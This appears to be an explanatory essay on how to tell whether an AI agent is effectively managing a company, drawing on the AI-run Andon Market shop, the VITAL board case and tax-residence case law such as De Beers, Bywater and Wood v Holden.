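# Detecting when an AI system is effectively managing a company

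## How companies are meant to be run, and where AI agents now fit

An AI system is effectively managing a company when it makes the company's highest-level decisions, even if people are officially in charge. Official papers will nearly always list people in those roles. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, allows only human beings on a board of directors, and Britain requires at least one human director. Determining whether an AI system is in charge therefore requires examining how the company actually makes its decisions.

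### Shareholders, directors and officers

A company is a legal person, separate from its owners. It can own a building, borrow money and owe tax, but people must act for it, and the law gives them different roles. Shareholders own the company. They elect the directors, can usually vote them out, and approve a few major steps such as a merger, but they don't run the business. The directors act together as a board, which holds the legal power to manage the company. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and a court can make them pay personally for a breach. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, to run the company from day to day. In a small firm one person often fills all of these roles, which is one reason titles are a poor guide to control.

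A board may meet only six times a year, so it delegates. Delaware's statute requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" the board, and in practice other people do most of the managing under the board's direction. Typically the directors pass a resolution that lets the chief executive sign contracts up to, say, $1 million, and the chief executive delegates smaller authorities to subordinates. The board decides on anything over the limit. The directors can withdraw the authority at any time, and they remain responsible for monitoring how the delegate uses it.

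The board should keep strategic decisions for itself, meaning those about the company's direction, major assets, financing or leadership. The rest are operational, such as reordering stock, setting a shift rota or answering a complaint. Which decisions count as strategic depends on the size of the business. Opening another shop is strategic for a chain of three but routine for a supermarket group. Operational decisions can also add up to a strategic one without anyone intending it. An AI agent free to set every price in a shop will, after a few months, have determined whether the shop is a discounter or a boutique, and the board will have no record of that decision in its minutes.

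### Four arrangements

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions, such as payments, orders or messages, without a person directing each one. For example, an agent might find a supplier, negotiate the price by email, place the order and pay the invoice. Directors already report in surveys that they use AI for tasks like summarising board packs, but a chatbot that does this is not an agent in this sense. Only a system that can act can take over a manager's job rather than help with it.

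A nominal director holds the office of director but does not make the decisions that go with it. Nominal directors existed long before AI. Firms in many financial centres supply them for a fee, and one professional may sit on a great many boards. The usual suspicion is that another person makes the decisions, but now a program could be making them.

How much an AI takes over varies a lot, and four arrangements cover most of the range. Suppose a furniture importer is considering whether to close one of its two warehouses.

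| Arrangement | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Compares the costs and recommends closure | The directors weigh the recommendation against other information and could well refuse it |
| AI decides within limits | Moves stock between the warehouses and cuts shifts, inside a budget that the board fixed | The board sets the limits, checks the results and keeps the closure decision |
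| AI decides, people sign | Settles on closure and drafts the resolution | The directors sign without examining the matter |
| No review | Gives notice on the lease and moves the stock | Nobody looks, before or after |

Each arrangement describes how a single decision is made, so one company can use all four in a week. An importer might let an agent reprice sofas without review while its directors spend a month arguing over a bank loan. That company's effective manager is human, even though its sales department is very automated.

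"AI advises" and "AI decides, people sign" are hard to tell apart because both leave behind an analysis from the AI, a board resolution that agrees with it, and signatures. The second is rubber-stamping, which means formally approving a decision without making it oneself, and the resolution alone doesn't reveal it. "AI decides within limits" is less troubling than it sounds, since it is ordinary delegation with an AI as the delegate. It stops being ordinary delegation if the limits are so wide that they exclude nothing, or if the directors stop checking.

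### A shop with an AI manager

The best-documented attempt to put an AI agent in charge of a business is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses, signed a three-year lease, then put an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, in charge of opening the shop and running it profitably. Luna was given internet access, a company credit card and $100,000 to spend. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It supervises the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. When an Axios reporter visited in April, the human attendants' work was greeting customers and restocking shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so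 you don't have to*, 2026).

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that its businesses have zero human "decision-makers". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name thirteen days after the shop opened, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and staff schedule changes as things no human approved beforehand. Broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties" went to people, whom the post calls the Board. If the post is accurate, the shop ran on "AI decides within limits", with little review of small decisions.

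Luna wrote the post in reply to sceptics on an internet forum, one of whom had asked for logs that would separate the human decisions from the AI's. The post gives a description but no logs. It also states that Luna owns the outcomes, but a language model's account of its own authority is weak evidence.

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, the first firing by an AI boss that the company knew of. Another member of staff confirmed the firing to Pirate Wires, but it is much less clear who decided on it. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under a staff handbook that Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would trigger a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and the lateness went on for weeks. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that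 Andon Labs then prompted Luna to run a "deep memory search" for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".

Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. It agreed to dismiss only after a member of Andon's staff told it that the employee had already had warnings and prompted it further. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. A person had also raised the matter in the first place, so the sequence looks closer to "AI advises" than to the headlines' account of an AI firing a human. One could even argue that the roles had swapped and the AI was signing off on a person's decision.

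Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have hesitated. If the replays included the staff's prompts, they show what a model recommends when someone asks it the question, but not whether it would notice the question unprompted, as a manager also has to.

The people at Andon Labs also kept the strategic decisions. They chose the city, signed the lease, provided the money and set the goal. They formally employ every worker, on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Luna may well be the effective manager of a shop, but on this evidence it isn't that of a company.

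Results since the summer have been poor. An SFGate reporter, whose account appears in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, with the original $100,000 down to $60,000 and revenue far behind the cost of running the AI. The reporter also complained that Luna "still needs human beings to rubber stamp any 'decision' it makes", which contradicts the April post. Taken literally, this supports Luna's autonomy, because if people approve whatever Luna proposes without thinking about it, then Luna is deciding, though the reporter meant it as a point against that autonomy. One clerk gave a different view to *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks that Slashdot also reproduces. He said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist", and that he sometimes ignores its instructions to go and check something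 in the back.

Outsiders can see the shop's prices, its stock and the sales figures on its monitors, and they know about the firing. Only Andon Labs knows how many of Luna's decisions a person prompted, corrected or blocked, and it has an interest in the answer. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, could see no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for the startup, and in September Andon Labs opened a waitlist for Pion, an agent that it advertises as able "to run any company fully autonomously". But the lab has also published unflattering information. In its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs concedes that none of its agents at that time had made a meaningful profit, "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team". Reports also disagree about which model Luna runs on. The Star says Claude Opus 4.8, and Stan says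 Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lab may have switched models or one report may be wrong, but an investigator who wanted to know what was managing the shop on a given day would first have to find out which model was running.

### An AI chief executive and an AI board member

Skyfall AI, a startup based in Toronto and San Francisco, wants to automate work further up the hierarchy. It has spent a year on systems meant to make the long-term decisions that executives usually make, and first tested them on the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small software or e-commerce business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. Accounts differ on how much the company hopes to automate. Sam Pasupalak, the chief executive, spoke of "a completely automated enterprise" in *Skyfall AI wants to buy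 a small tech business* (Hemmadi, 2026). According to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026), the founders hope to automate all of a company's operational work with few humans, or maybe none.

So far, all of this is only Skyfall's own plan. People would choose the business to buy, pay for it and install the AI, which are an owner's decisions. If the business is a Delaware corporation, it will also need human directors. If those directors let the AI set the budget, the product and the hiring, and sign what it sends them, they will be a very clear case of nominal directors.

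Skyfall has promised to double the business's revenue within six months and to publish its failures along with its successes. UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) rightly praises this promise. But revenue only measures how good the decisions were. To show who made them, Skyfall would also have to report every time a person stepped in.

The most often cited case shows that an AI system's title proves little about its actual role. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm interested in drugs for age-related diseases, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would be the sixth member and would vote on each investment like the others. Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member*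 repeated the phrase "equal member" and guessed that the firm probably wanted media attention.

VITAL, an AI system used by a Hong Kong venture fund, was in practice a board observer, although headlines reported that it had a seat. Hong Kong law allows only people and, in some private companies, other companies to be directors. But the fund's directors would not invest without VITAL's agreement. That gave it a veto over some of a venture fund's most strategic decisions, whereas a sixth board member could be outvoted five to one. VITAL may therefore have had more influence than the headlines suggested, even though it had less legal standing.

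The VITAL case still belongs under "AI advises". The directors had made the rule about agreement themselves and could drop it, and they chose among the deals that passed. VITAL only analysed data and took no actions, so it was not an AI agent. Evidence that the directors had stopped forming their own views would change this classification, but only the firm could have supplied it.

### Who needs to know

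Creditors care who runs a company because a failed company often can't pay them. In many countries a liquidator, the person who winds up a failed company, can pursue its directors personally if they let it keep trading when they should have stopped. An AI agent has no assets to pursue. Whether the directors made the bad decisions or let a program make them affects what the liquidator has to prove and what defence the directors can offer.

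Auditors have to establish that someone with authority approved a company's transactions, and they ask management to vouch in writing for the judgements behind the accounts. If an agent made those judgements, the managers who sign are vouching for judgements they may not understand. Company registries have a similar problem. Britain's now requires directors to verify their identity, which confirms that they exist but not that they make the company's decisions. A proposal in Delaware would instead create a form of company, the AIC, whose legally recognised manager is an AI agent.

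Courts face this question whenever a case depends on what a company knew or why it acted. If the dismissed clerk in San Francisco had sued, it would have mattered why the clerk was dismissed and whether the reason was Luna's or that of the person who kept prompting it.

Tax authorities have the most direct interest in who runs a company, since many countries tax a company as a resident if its highest-level decisions are made there. They also have the most practice at finding out who makes those decisions, because for over a century they have dealt with boards that met in one country and signed what somebody in another had already decided.

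## How courts find where a company is really managed

Countries generally tax residents on their worldwide income and non-residents only on income earned inside their borders. A company with profits abroad can therefore owe a country a lot of tax or almost none, depending on whether it counts as a resident. A person's residence is usually easy to determine from where they live, but a company doesn't live anywhere, so the law has to choose some other fact about it to decide where it is resident.

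Britain and South Africa treat a company as resident for tax if it is registered there or really managed there. The United States goes by registration, which is the easiest fact to check. But registering takes only a form and a fee, and founders can choose a country they never visit. If Britain used registration alone, the owners of a London business could register it in a country without income tax, keep running it from London, and pay Britain nothing on its foreign profits. The British tax authority's manual, HMRC's *INTM120060*, explains that the management test now matters mainly for companies incorporated abroad.

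### The De Beers rule

The management test began with two companies that were registered in England but disputed that they were resident there. Cesena Sulphur did all its manufacturing in Italy. The Calcutta Jute Mills Company had its mills, books and money in India, where a firm of managers entirely controlled the works. Both boards met in England. In 1876 a court held that both companies were resident in England because their directors made the most important decisions at those meetings, as judges in the High Court of Australia later summarised it in *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016). The Calcutta finding looks generous today, because London received little from India except money for its expenses, which suggests the directors may not have decided very much.

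Thirty years later, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, turned this reasoning into a general rule in *De Beers Consolidated Mines Ltd v Howe, Surveyor of Taxes* (1906). The company was registered in the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, where it mined its diamonds and sold them to a syndicate. Its head office and shareholder meetings were also there, and some of its directors met there weekly. But most of the directors lived in England and controlled all the important business from London, except the mining itself. The London board negotiated the syndicate contracts, set policy on selling diamonds and developing mines, and decided how to use the profits and who would join the board.

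Lord Loreburn held that a company resides where it carries on its real business, which is "where the central management and control actually abides". On that basis, De Beers was resident in Britain. Lawyers still call this the central management and control test.

"Central" means the highest level of control. A manager can have wide powers over a large operation without reaching that level. In a 1940 Australian case about the Koitaki rubber company, a manager in Papua had full authority over growing, packing and exporting the rubber, but he was closely supervised from Sydney, where policy and finance were controlled. The judge found that control was in Sydney alone.

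"Actually" means that a court considers what people did, regardless of the powers they held on paper. For example, a director who could have vetoed a sale but never reviewed it did not control the sale.

Lord Loreburn also called the issue "a pure question of fact", which a court answers by studying how the company conducts its business. No single feature settles it. In *Bywater*, Justice Gordon listed several that count as evidence, such as the registered office, the homes of the directors and shareholders, the site of the meetings and the location of the books. This approach makes the outcome less predictable, because a company can't look up its residence in a document and a finding about one company doesn't bind a court that is looking at another.

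The board usually makes the highest-level decisions, so a company is usually resident where its board meets. In *De Beers*, the directors were running the company as its constitution intended, and the only dispute was about which of their two meeting places mattered. The court did not decide where a company would be resident if someone other than its directors was in charge.

### A parent company that took over without authority

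That situation reached the House of Lords half a century later, in *Unit Construction Company Ltd v Bullock (Inspector of Taxes)* (decided in 1959 but usually cited as 1960, the date of its law report). Alfred Booth & Co, an English company, owned three subsidiaries registered in Kenya, each with its own directors. Each subsidiary's articles of association, which are part of a company's constitution, gave those directors the management of the business and let them meet anywhere outside the United Kingdom. The founders chose that wording to keep the subsidiaries resident only in East Africa.

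The subsidiaries did badly, and in 1950 the parent's directors decided to run them from London. They signed no agreement with the subsidiaries and left the articles unchanged. They announced the decision to the group's senior representative in East Africa, who chaired all three boards, and he accepted it. According to a fuller report of the case, *Bullock (HM Inspector of Taxes) v The Unit Construction Company, Ltd* (1959), the parent then made all the major decisions and many of the minor ones. The local directors still handled day-to-day trading, within policies the parent set, and some of them could not see all of their own companies' documents.

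Another Booth subsidiary, Unit Construction, paid the three companies £124,000 over 1952 and 1953. It could deduct this from its taxable profits only if they were resident in the United Kingdom. So, contrary to what one would expect, the taxpayer argued that the three companies were run from London despite their constitutions, while the tax inspector argued that the constitutions should prevail. Viscount Simonds remarked that victory for the inspector would have "probably deplorable consequences for the Revenue".

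The inspector still had a serious argument that the parent's control was irregular and perhaps unlawful, and that a court should not give legal effect to something the companies' own rules forbade. The earlier cases in which judges spoke of "control" involved boards that followed their constitutions, so the judges' words might not apply to an outsider who took control from the board. The High Court and the Court of Appeal both accepted this argument.

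The Lords unanimously rejected this argument, although Simonds admitted that he could find no precedent. The tax commissioners who first heard the case had found that the Kenyan directors were "standing aside in all matters of real importance", and the inspector's lawyers could not challenge that finding. If a court ignored everything London did, it would therefore be left with a company that nobody managed. Simonds wrote that he might disregard existing facts, but "I cannot invent facts which do not exist", in a passage reprinted in TaxTMI's *1959 (11) TMI 60* (1959). Lord Radcliffe similarly reasoned that the articles of association prescribed what ought to happen, but could not create management in Africa that did not exist.

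The inspector worried that companies could now change their tax liability by moving control back and forth, and Lord Cohen agreed that they could. But a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can also rewrite the subsidiary's articles without much trouble, so a test based on the articles would be no harder to manipulate.

Alfred Booth & Co owned the subsidiaries before and after 1950, and could have replaced their directors throughout that time. The articles didn't change either. Only the people making the decisions changed in 1950, and the Lords treated that as enough. *Unit Construction* is therefore the model for control by an actor with no formal authority. The London board held no office in the subsidiaries and had no contract to manage them, yet it had their central management and control.

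The reports differ on how completely the local boards had stopped working. According to the case summary, the Kenyan directors never met as boards. The Court of Appeal, however, described minute books that recorded meetings on irregular dates. Most of the business was formal, and the few more important decisions had already been made in London. Perhaps the summary's author didn't count these meetings because so little happened at them. The difference mattered later because it left room to argue that an outsider takes control only when the board fails to meet, and that a company can protect itself by holding meetings and keeping good minutes.

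### Four companies and an accountant in Sydney

In *Bywater*, four companies disputed an Australian tax assessment by arguing that they were managed abroad, because their directors lived and met there. Chemical Trustee and Derrin were registered in Britain, Bywater in the Bahamas and Hua Wang Bank in Samoa. All four made profits by trading shares on the Australian stock exchange, and the Australian tax commissioner assessed them for tax on those profits in 2010.

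Peter Borgas, the main director of Bywater, Chemical Trustee and Derrin, ran a business in Neuchâtel, Switzerland, that supplied directors to companies. He testified that he had made all of Chemical Trustee's commercial judgements, and the company produced a volume of documents to support this. The trial judge, Justice Perram, found the testimony untruthful and the documents contrived to match it. He found that "nothing happened in Neuchâtel but the generation of pieces of paper", and that Vanda Gould, an accountant in Sydney, had made the decisions.

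Gould had hidden his connection to Chemical Trustee well. Its registered shareholder, a company owned by a firm of London accountants, held the shares for a Cayman Islands company whose only recorded director and shareholder was Borgas. But the Cayman company's articles made Gould its "Appointor", which let him add members, who could replace the directors. A separate deed recorded that a nominee would hold the shares on his behalf. Perram treated these documents as support for his conclusion and also relied on detailed evidence of what Gould did, including how he micromanaged Chemical Trustee's reporting and banking.

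The minutes were evidence against the companies that had kept them. Chemical Trustee and Derrin seldom recorded more than one directors' meeting a year besides the annual general meeting. The directors adopted the accounts, noted that there was no dividend, and fixed their own pay and the auditors'. The minutes contain no discussion of share trading, which was the companies' business, or of any other matter of substance. Bywater had no minutes, and its only corporate record was a cashbook kept by a London accountancy firm.

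The directors in Samoa were mostly employees of a firm that provided company services. Hua Wang Bank took deposits from Gould's clients and lent money to entities connected with them, but its directors knew nothing about the depositors or borrowers and took no interest in whether the loans were risky. They carried out every transaction on Gould's instructions, and there was no evidence that they had ever refused one as a breach of their duties. Three of them told the court that they would have refused an unlawful transaction, but Perram found this statement "empty" because they knew too little about the business.

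By the time the case reached the High Court of Australia, the companies no longer disputed these facts but argued about what they meant. Their lawyers said the directors' acts were the real exercise of control, because no trade could happen until the directors acted on Gould's wishes. They argued that an outsider could displace a board only if he had a legal right to command it or if he bypassed it altogether, as the Booth directors had bypassed the boards in Kenya, whereas Gould had gone through these companies' boards.

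All five judges rejected this. The minutes didn't show careful attention to formality, and even perfect formality would not have helped, because Perram had found that the directors acted "without thought". The court then considered usurpation, in which an outsider makes decisions that belong to the board, rather than advising or influencing it. The judges saw no reason why this should be less of a usurpation when the directors meet only to act out the outsider's decision than when the board never meets. This reasoning closed the gap that *Unit Construction* had left.

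Hua Wang Bank also argued that its business was so simple that the right decision was always obvious and the directors had no need to think. This argument may well appeal to companies that automate routine work. The court answered that the bank had traded for years and that each of its many transactions had required significant decisions. Gould had made all of them, and the directors had no work to do because he was in control.

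The companies also warned that a test based on what goes on in directors' minds would make tax liability uncertain and lead to more lawsuits. The judges thought this danger exaggerated, because courts already decide whether directors have informed themselves and acted in a company's interests, and a board that makes independent judgements looks very different from one that only signs. Their reasoning is convincing for Borgas, whose role the trial judge called "fake", but less so for an honest board that leans heavily on one adviser. The court conceded that difficult cases of that kind will sometimes arise. It accepted, for instance, an earlier decision that directors on Norfolk Island were managing their company even though they followed accountants' detailed advice, because they had judged the advice on its merits and would have refused an improper instruction. *Bywater* settles that meetings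 alone don't prove management, but its facts were too extreme to show how much thought a board has to give.

### Place of effective management

If a company is registered in one country and its directors run it from another, both countries may tax all of its profits. Countries sign tax treaties to prevent this, and many of these treaties follow a model written by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. For years the model had a tie-breaker for companies that were resident in two countries under those countries' own laws. For the treaty's purposes, such a company was resident only in the country that contained its place of effective management.

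The OECD's commentary on its model tax convention, which Justice Gordon quoted in *Bywater*, defined a company's place of effective management as the place where people in substance make the "key management and commercial decisions" that the business needs. This is ordinarily where the most senior person or group, such as the board, makes its decisions, but the commentary gave no definitive rule. The OECD rejected registration as a tie-breaker because it was "purely formal".

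The OECD (2017) changed the tie-breaker in its model treaty. South Africa's tax authority, SARS, explains in *Interpretation Note 6 (Issue 3)* (2023) that officials from the two countries now try to agree on where the company is resident, considering its place of effective management, its place of incorporation and anything else that is relevant. If they can't agree, the company gets only whatever treaty relief they choose to allow. Effective management was a factual test that a court could apply, and is now one factor in a negotiation. The new approach is harder for companies to abuse but also harder for them to predict. The test has kept much of its importance because treaties don't change automatically when the model does, and most of those in force still use the older tie-breaker. Some countries also use effective management in their own law to decide whether a foreign company is resident.

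South Africa is one of these, and India became another in 2017. India's earlier law treated a foreign company as resident only if its control and management were wholly in India, so a company could avoid residence by moving a few insignificant events abroad. The Central Board of Direct Taxes' *Guiding Principles for determination of Place of Effective Management* (2017) explains how officials should apply the new test, and much of its wording matches the South African guidance. The test exempts companies with a turnover of 500 million rupees or less, according to the Board's *Circular No. 25 of 2017* (2017).

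Both authorities separate key decisions from daily management, and they use the same examples. Opening a major new factory or dropping an important product line is a key decision. The plant manager's decisions about repairs, quality controls and staff policies are operational, and officials should generally ignore them. SARS adds that which decisions count as key depends on the type of business. In some companies every contract is a key decision, while in others the key decision is setting the standard prices, and the individual contracts that follow from them are routine. Where one person makes both kinds of decision, officials have to look only at where the person makes the key ones.

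A board's meeting place counts if the directors keep their authority and use it to make the key decisions. If they have handed those decisions to managers and routinely ratify the results, the managers' location counts instead. SARS asks whether the directors had enough information, suitable experience and reasonable time to decide, and what happened at any "pre-meeting" before the official one. It also suggests looking at how the board handled a crisis. This is useful because a crisis rarely leaves time to make somebody else's decision look like the board's. The company has to prove where its effective management is and keep the evidence.

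A limit on a company's authority can also show who is in charge. SARS gives the example of a company whose success depends on long-term sales contracts. Its managers can sign contracts worth up to 10 million rand, and the parent company decides on anything larger. Because 90% of the contracts are larger, SARS concludes that the parent may have usurped the company's management. The Central Board of Direct Taxes gives a similar example with a limit of one million rupees, which more than 99% of contracts exceed. Counting the contracts on each side of the limit shows how few the company can make on its own, which an investigator could miss by reading only the rule.

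India gives some weight to where a board meets. If a company has an active business outside India, as the guidance defines it, officials presume that it is effectively managed abroad as long as most of its board meetings are held there. They can rebut the presumption by showing that the directors are "standing aside" while a parent company or another person resident in India uses their powers. British tax commissioners used the same phrase about the boards in Kenya.

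### When the two tests disagree

The tests of "central management and control" and "place of effective management" usually lead to the same place. In *Bywater* the companies accepted that the two would coincide on their facts, since Gould made all the decisions, large and small, in Sydney. But Gordon warned that they are different concepts and that satisfying one doesn't guarantee satisfying the other.

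Suppose a company registered in Jersey sells booking software to hotels and is open about how it is run. Its directors meet in London every month, where they read the board papers, argue, and decide on takeovers, loans and the choice of chief executive. The chief executive and forty staff work in Zurich, where they set prices, sign up hotels and decide which features to build next.

Under the *De Beers* rule the company is resident in Britain, because the highest level of control is in London. Much of the work happens in Zurich, as it did at the diamond mines, but under direction from elsewhere. The parties in *Bywater*, however, agreed that effective management in Swiss law is where people make the day-to-day business decisions, and that strategic decisions count for less. On that definition, the company's effective management is in Zurich. The OECD's old commentary stressed key decisions,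 so it would probably favor London, although pricing and product design might be key decisions for a software company. The answer therefore depends on which level of decision matters under the test, as well as on the facts.

### Finding "who" on the way to "where"

Judges and officials developed both tests to decide which country a company is managed from. They often have to find out who runs the company, but only precisely enough to pick a country. In *Unit Construction*, three members of the parent's board divided responsibility for the African businesses between them from 1952. One took trading and mining, one building, and one hides and tanning. The Lords had no reason to ask whether any of them dominated the others, because all three sat on the board in London.

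The same limit means that some hidden managers never come to a tax court's attention. If Gould had lived in Neuchâtel and dictated every trade to Borgas there, the companies' management would have been in Switzerland, as they claimed. Their directors would still have been nominal, but the commissioner would have had no reason to prove it, at least under this test.

The guidance from South Africa and India comes closest to treating who manages a company as a separate question from where it is managed. Officials in both countries first identify who makes the key decisions and then establish where they are made. But neither authority had software in mind. The South African Revenue Service tells its officials to look for the "persons" who make the decisions, and India's Central Board of Direct Taxes tells its officials to look for the "person or persons" who actually make them.

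## When directors decide and when they only sign

Tax courts can easily identify directors who leave the running of a company entirely to others, as the Kenyan boards did in *Unit Construction*. Most nominal directors are harder to spot because they meet, read some papers and sign what somebody else has proposed, and honest boards also usually accept other people's proposals. British judges have therefore had to work out how much a director must do before a signature counts as a decision, and they still disagree on one important point.

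### Advice, influence, instruction and usurpation

Suppose the owner of a furniture importer lives abroad and thinks the company should close one of its two warehouses. The owner gives advice by sending the directors some figures and a recommendation. The owner has influence if the directors also have a reason to agree that is unrelated to the figures, such as knowing that the owner wants the closure and could replace them. The owner gives an instruction by telling the directors to close the warehouse, and they obey because they were told to. If they simply carry out the instruction, or if the owner bypasses them and calls the landlord to arrange the closure, the result is usurpation, as in *Bywater*.

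Lord Justice Chadwick set out the legal test in the Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), which lawyers call *Wood v Holden*. A court first establishes whether the company's board or shareholders' meeting exercised control, or someone acted without regard to them. If the board did act, the court distinguishes an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who "dictates the decisions which are to be taken". The board keeps control however strong the outsider's influence, unless the outsider dictates its decisions or bypasses it.

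A court has to look more at what the directors did once the owner's email arrived than at how it was worded, because a polite request can work as an order if they treat it as one. Mr Justice Park, who heard *Wood v Holden* before it reached the Court of Appeal, reviewed four earlier cases in which companies did what people in another country proposed. Some of those judgments called the proposals instructions. The local boards took no initiatives and everyone expected them to agree, but the boards kept control because the people making the proposals "left it to the local boards to do it".

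### A company with two decisions to make

Ron and Gail Wood owned a chain of greetings-card shops and expected a large capital gains tax bill when they sold it. On the advice of the accountancy firm Price Waterhouse, they gave about half of the shares to a British Virgin Islands company owned by family trusts. When the tax rules changed, Price Waterhouse added a Dutch company, Eulalia, to the plan. In July 1996 Eulalia bought those shares from the Virgin Islands company for £23.7 million, using an interest-free loan from the seller, and in October it sold them to an outside buyer for £30.8 million. The July sale would produce no taxable gain if both companies were resident outside Britain. About £12.3 million of tax depended on where Eulalia was resident.

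Eulalia's only director was a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Price Waterhouse had arranged the appointment, drafted the purchase agreement and supplied the price of £23.7 million. ABN AMRO changed only some names, addresses and a registration number before signing the agreement, and there was no evidence that it had considered how the price was calculated. The special commissioners, who heard the case first, ruled against the Woods. They reasoned that an effective decision requires "some minimum level of information", and that a director who merely signs hasn't made one.

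Park reversed the commissioners' ruling, and the Court of Appeal agreed with him. The commissioners themselves had found that ABN AMRO did not stand aside. Its representatives signed the documents, so Chadwick concluded that they must have decided to sign. There was no evidence that anyone dictated to them, and he thought a major bank was unlikely to let a client's advisers do so. Eulalia existed only to buy and sell one shareholding, so there was nothing else to manage. Chadwick also held that ill-informed decisions "remain management decisions", even if a director breaches a duty by making them. Sir Christopher Staughton added that ABN AMRO had every incentive to go along with the plan but "had the right to refuse if it wished". The House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal, as Accountancy Age's *Taxman hit by Dutch residency blow* reported.

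Chadwick's inference from signing to deciding is the weakest part of this reasoning. Nominal directors sign documents too, so the same inference would show that they all make decisions. The evidence of a decision was much better for the October sale. By then, ABN AMRO had engaged Price Waterhouse to act for Eulalia, received two written reports and a recommendation from the firm, and confirmed in writing that it agreed with the drafts. There was less evidence for the July purchase, although Eulalia had little reason to haggle because it was buying from its own parent with its parent's money.

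Even the October sale needed little thought. The commissioners said that "to a considerable extent the decision made itself", because refusing terms that the other shareholders and the managers had accepted might have damaged the business and the value of Eulalia's shares.

### A director who signed what arrived by fax

The First-tier Tribunal reached the opposite conclusion in *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009). Laerstate was a Dutch company owned by Dieter Bock, a German investor. In December 1992 it agreed to buy a large stake in Lonrho, a British company, with money Bock had borrowed. Two months later Bock became Lonrho's joint chief executive in London. In 1996 Laerstate sold 143 million Lonrho shares to the mining company Anglo American for 180p each, or about £258 million in total. Britain could tax the gain if Laerstate was resident there.

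For most of this period Laerstate had two directors, Bock and Johannes Trapman, a Dutch businessman who took no pay for the role. The resolution Trapman signed to approve the original purchase described an outright purchase of 43 million shares as a call option and omitted separate options over another 45 million. In March 1996 solicitors faxed him a notice that gave the price of those optioned shares as £90.5 million, and asked him to sign it and send it on by five o'clock. He signed it, and the tribunal found that the solicitors had given him no advice about it. A month later the two directors resolved to make an option agreement with Anglo, probably without a draft in front of them. Bock then negotiated further changes, and Trapman signed the final version.

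The First-tier Tribunal concluded that Trapman had not really taken part in the decisions, "as opposed to signing documents that were sent to him". Bock had managed the company, to a substantial extent from Britain, so it was resident there. Lawyers cite the case as a limit on *Wood v Holden*. A director may decide on poor information, but one who lacks the minimum needed to say yes or no hasn't made a decision. Trapman knew broadly what Bock was doing, and he once queried small differences between two versions of a letter. That wasn't enough, because he often didn't know the terms of what he was approving.

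*Directors' meetings* (Hughes, 2017) lists other weaknesses. Laerstate held no board meetings for long periods while Bock was busy managing it, and some of its meetings only recorded what he had already decided. But Bock was also a director with authority to act for the company, so *Laerstate* is not a pure test of signing.

Bock resigned as a director of Laerstate on 30 August 1996, less than a month before the company gave notice that it intended to sell its shares to Anglo. He testified that he had left the choice entirely to Trapman. The tribunal did not accept that the sale was out of Bock's control, and suspected that he had resigned because he thought he should not be a director when it happened.

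### Directors who checked only the law

*Laerstate* left open what happens when directors fully understand the documents but never consider whether the deal is a good idea. Three levels of court considered that question, the last being the Court of Appeal in *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020).

Development Securities, a British group, owned companies and properties that had lost value. In 2004 its advisers, PwC, designed a scheme to enlarge those losses for tax purposes. Three new companies in Jersey would buy the assets for their original cost plus an allowance for inflation, which was far more than they were worth. The Jersey companies would then become resident in Britain and dispose of the assets at a loss that the group could set against its gains. PwC proposed, for example, that one Jersey company should pay £27.4 million for companies worth £17.6 million. The group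 hoped to save about £8 million in tax, but the scheme would work only if the buyers were resident in Jersey when they bought the assets.

Three professional directors based on the island sat on each Jersey company's board with the parent's company secretary. The first meeting ran from eleven until four, with a break for lunch. The directors took advice from lawyers in England and Jersey and telephoned PwC about stamp duty. At a later meeting, they spotted a mismatch in a notice period. They approved the purchases and, about six weeks after the companies were formed, resigned as planned.

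Nobody recorded any discussion of whether the purchases were worthwhile. The formal minutes said that the board had approved the options "after consideration", but the note-taker's handwritten notes said that it would sign "upon receipt of instruction ex DS Plc", meaning the parent. The First-tier Tribunal thought the handwritten notes more revealing. In 2017 it ruled for the tax authority, finding that the directors had treated the parent's approval as an order and had checked only whether they could lawfully carry it out. The parent had made the strategic decision, which was whether the scheme, assuming it was legal, was a good plan for the companies. The tribunal stressed that the directors had not signed mindlessly or behaved improperly. But the companies stood to gain nothing from overpaying, and the tribunal could see no reason for the directors to go ahead except that the parent wanted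 it.

The Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling in 2019 in *Development Securities v HMRC*. The judges noted that the parent had funded the overpayment, so the companies were no worse off, and that directors of a wholly owned, solvent subsidiary should mainly consider its shareholder's interests. They also thought that a long meeting and a query about stamp duty made it hard to conclude that the directors had signed without considering the decision. They saw the parent's resolution as a shareholder's authorisation, not an order from outside.

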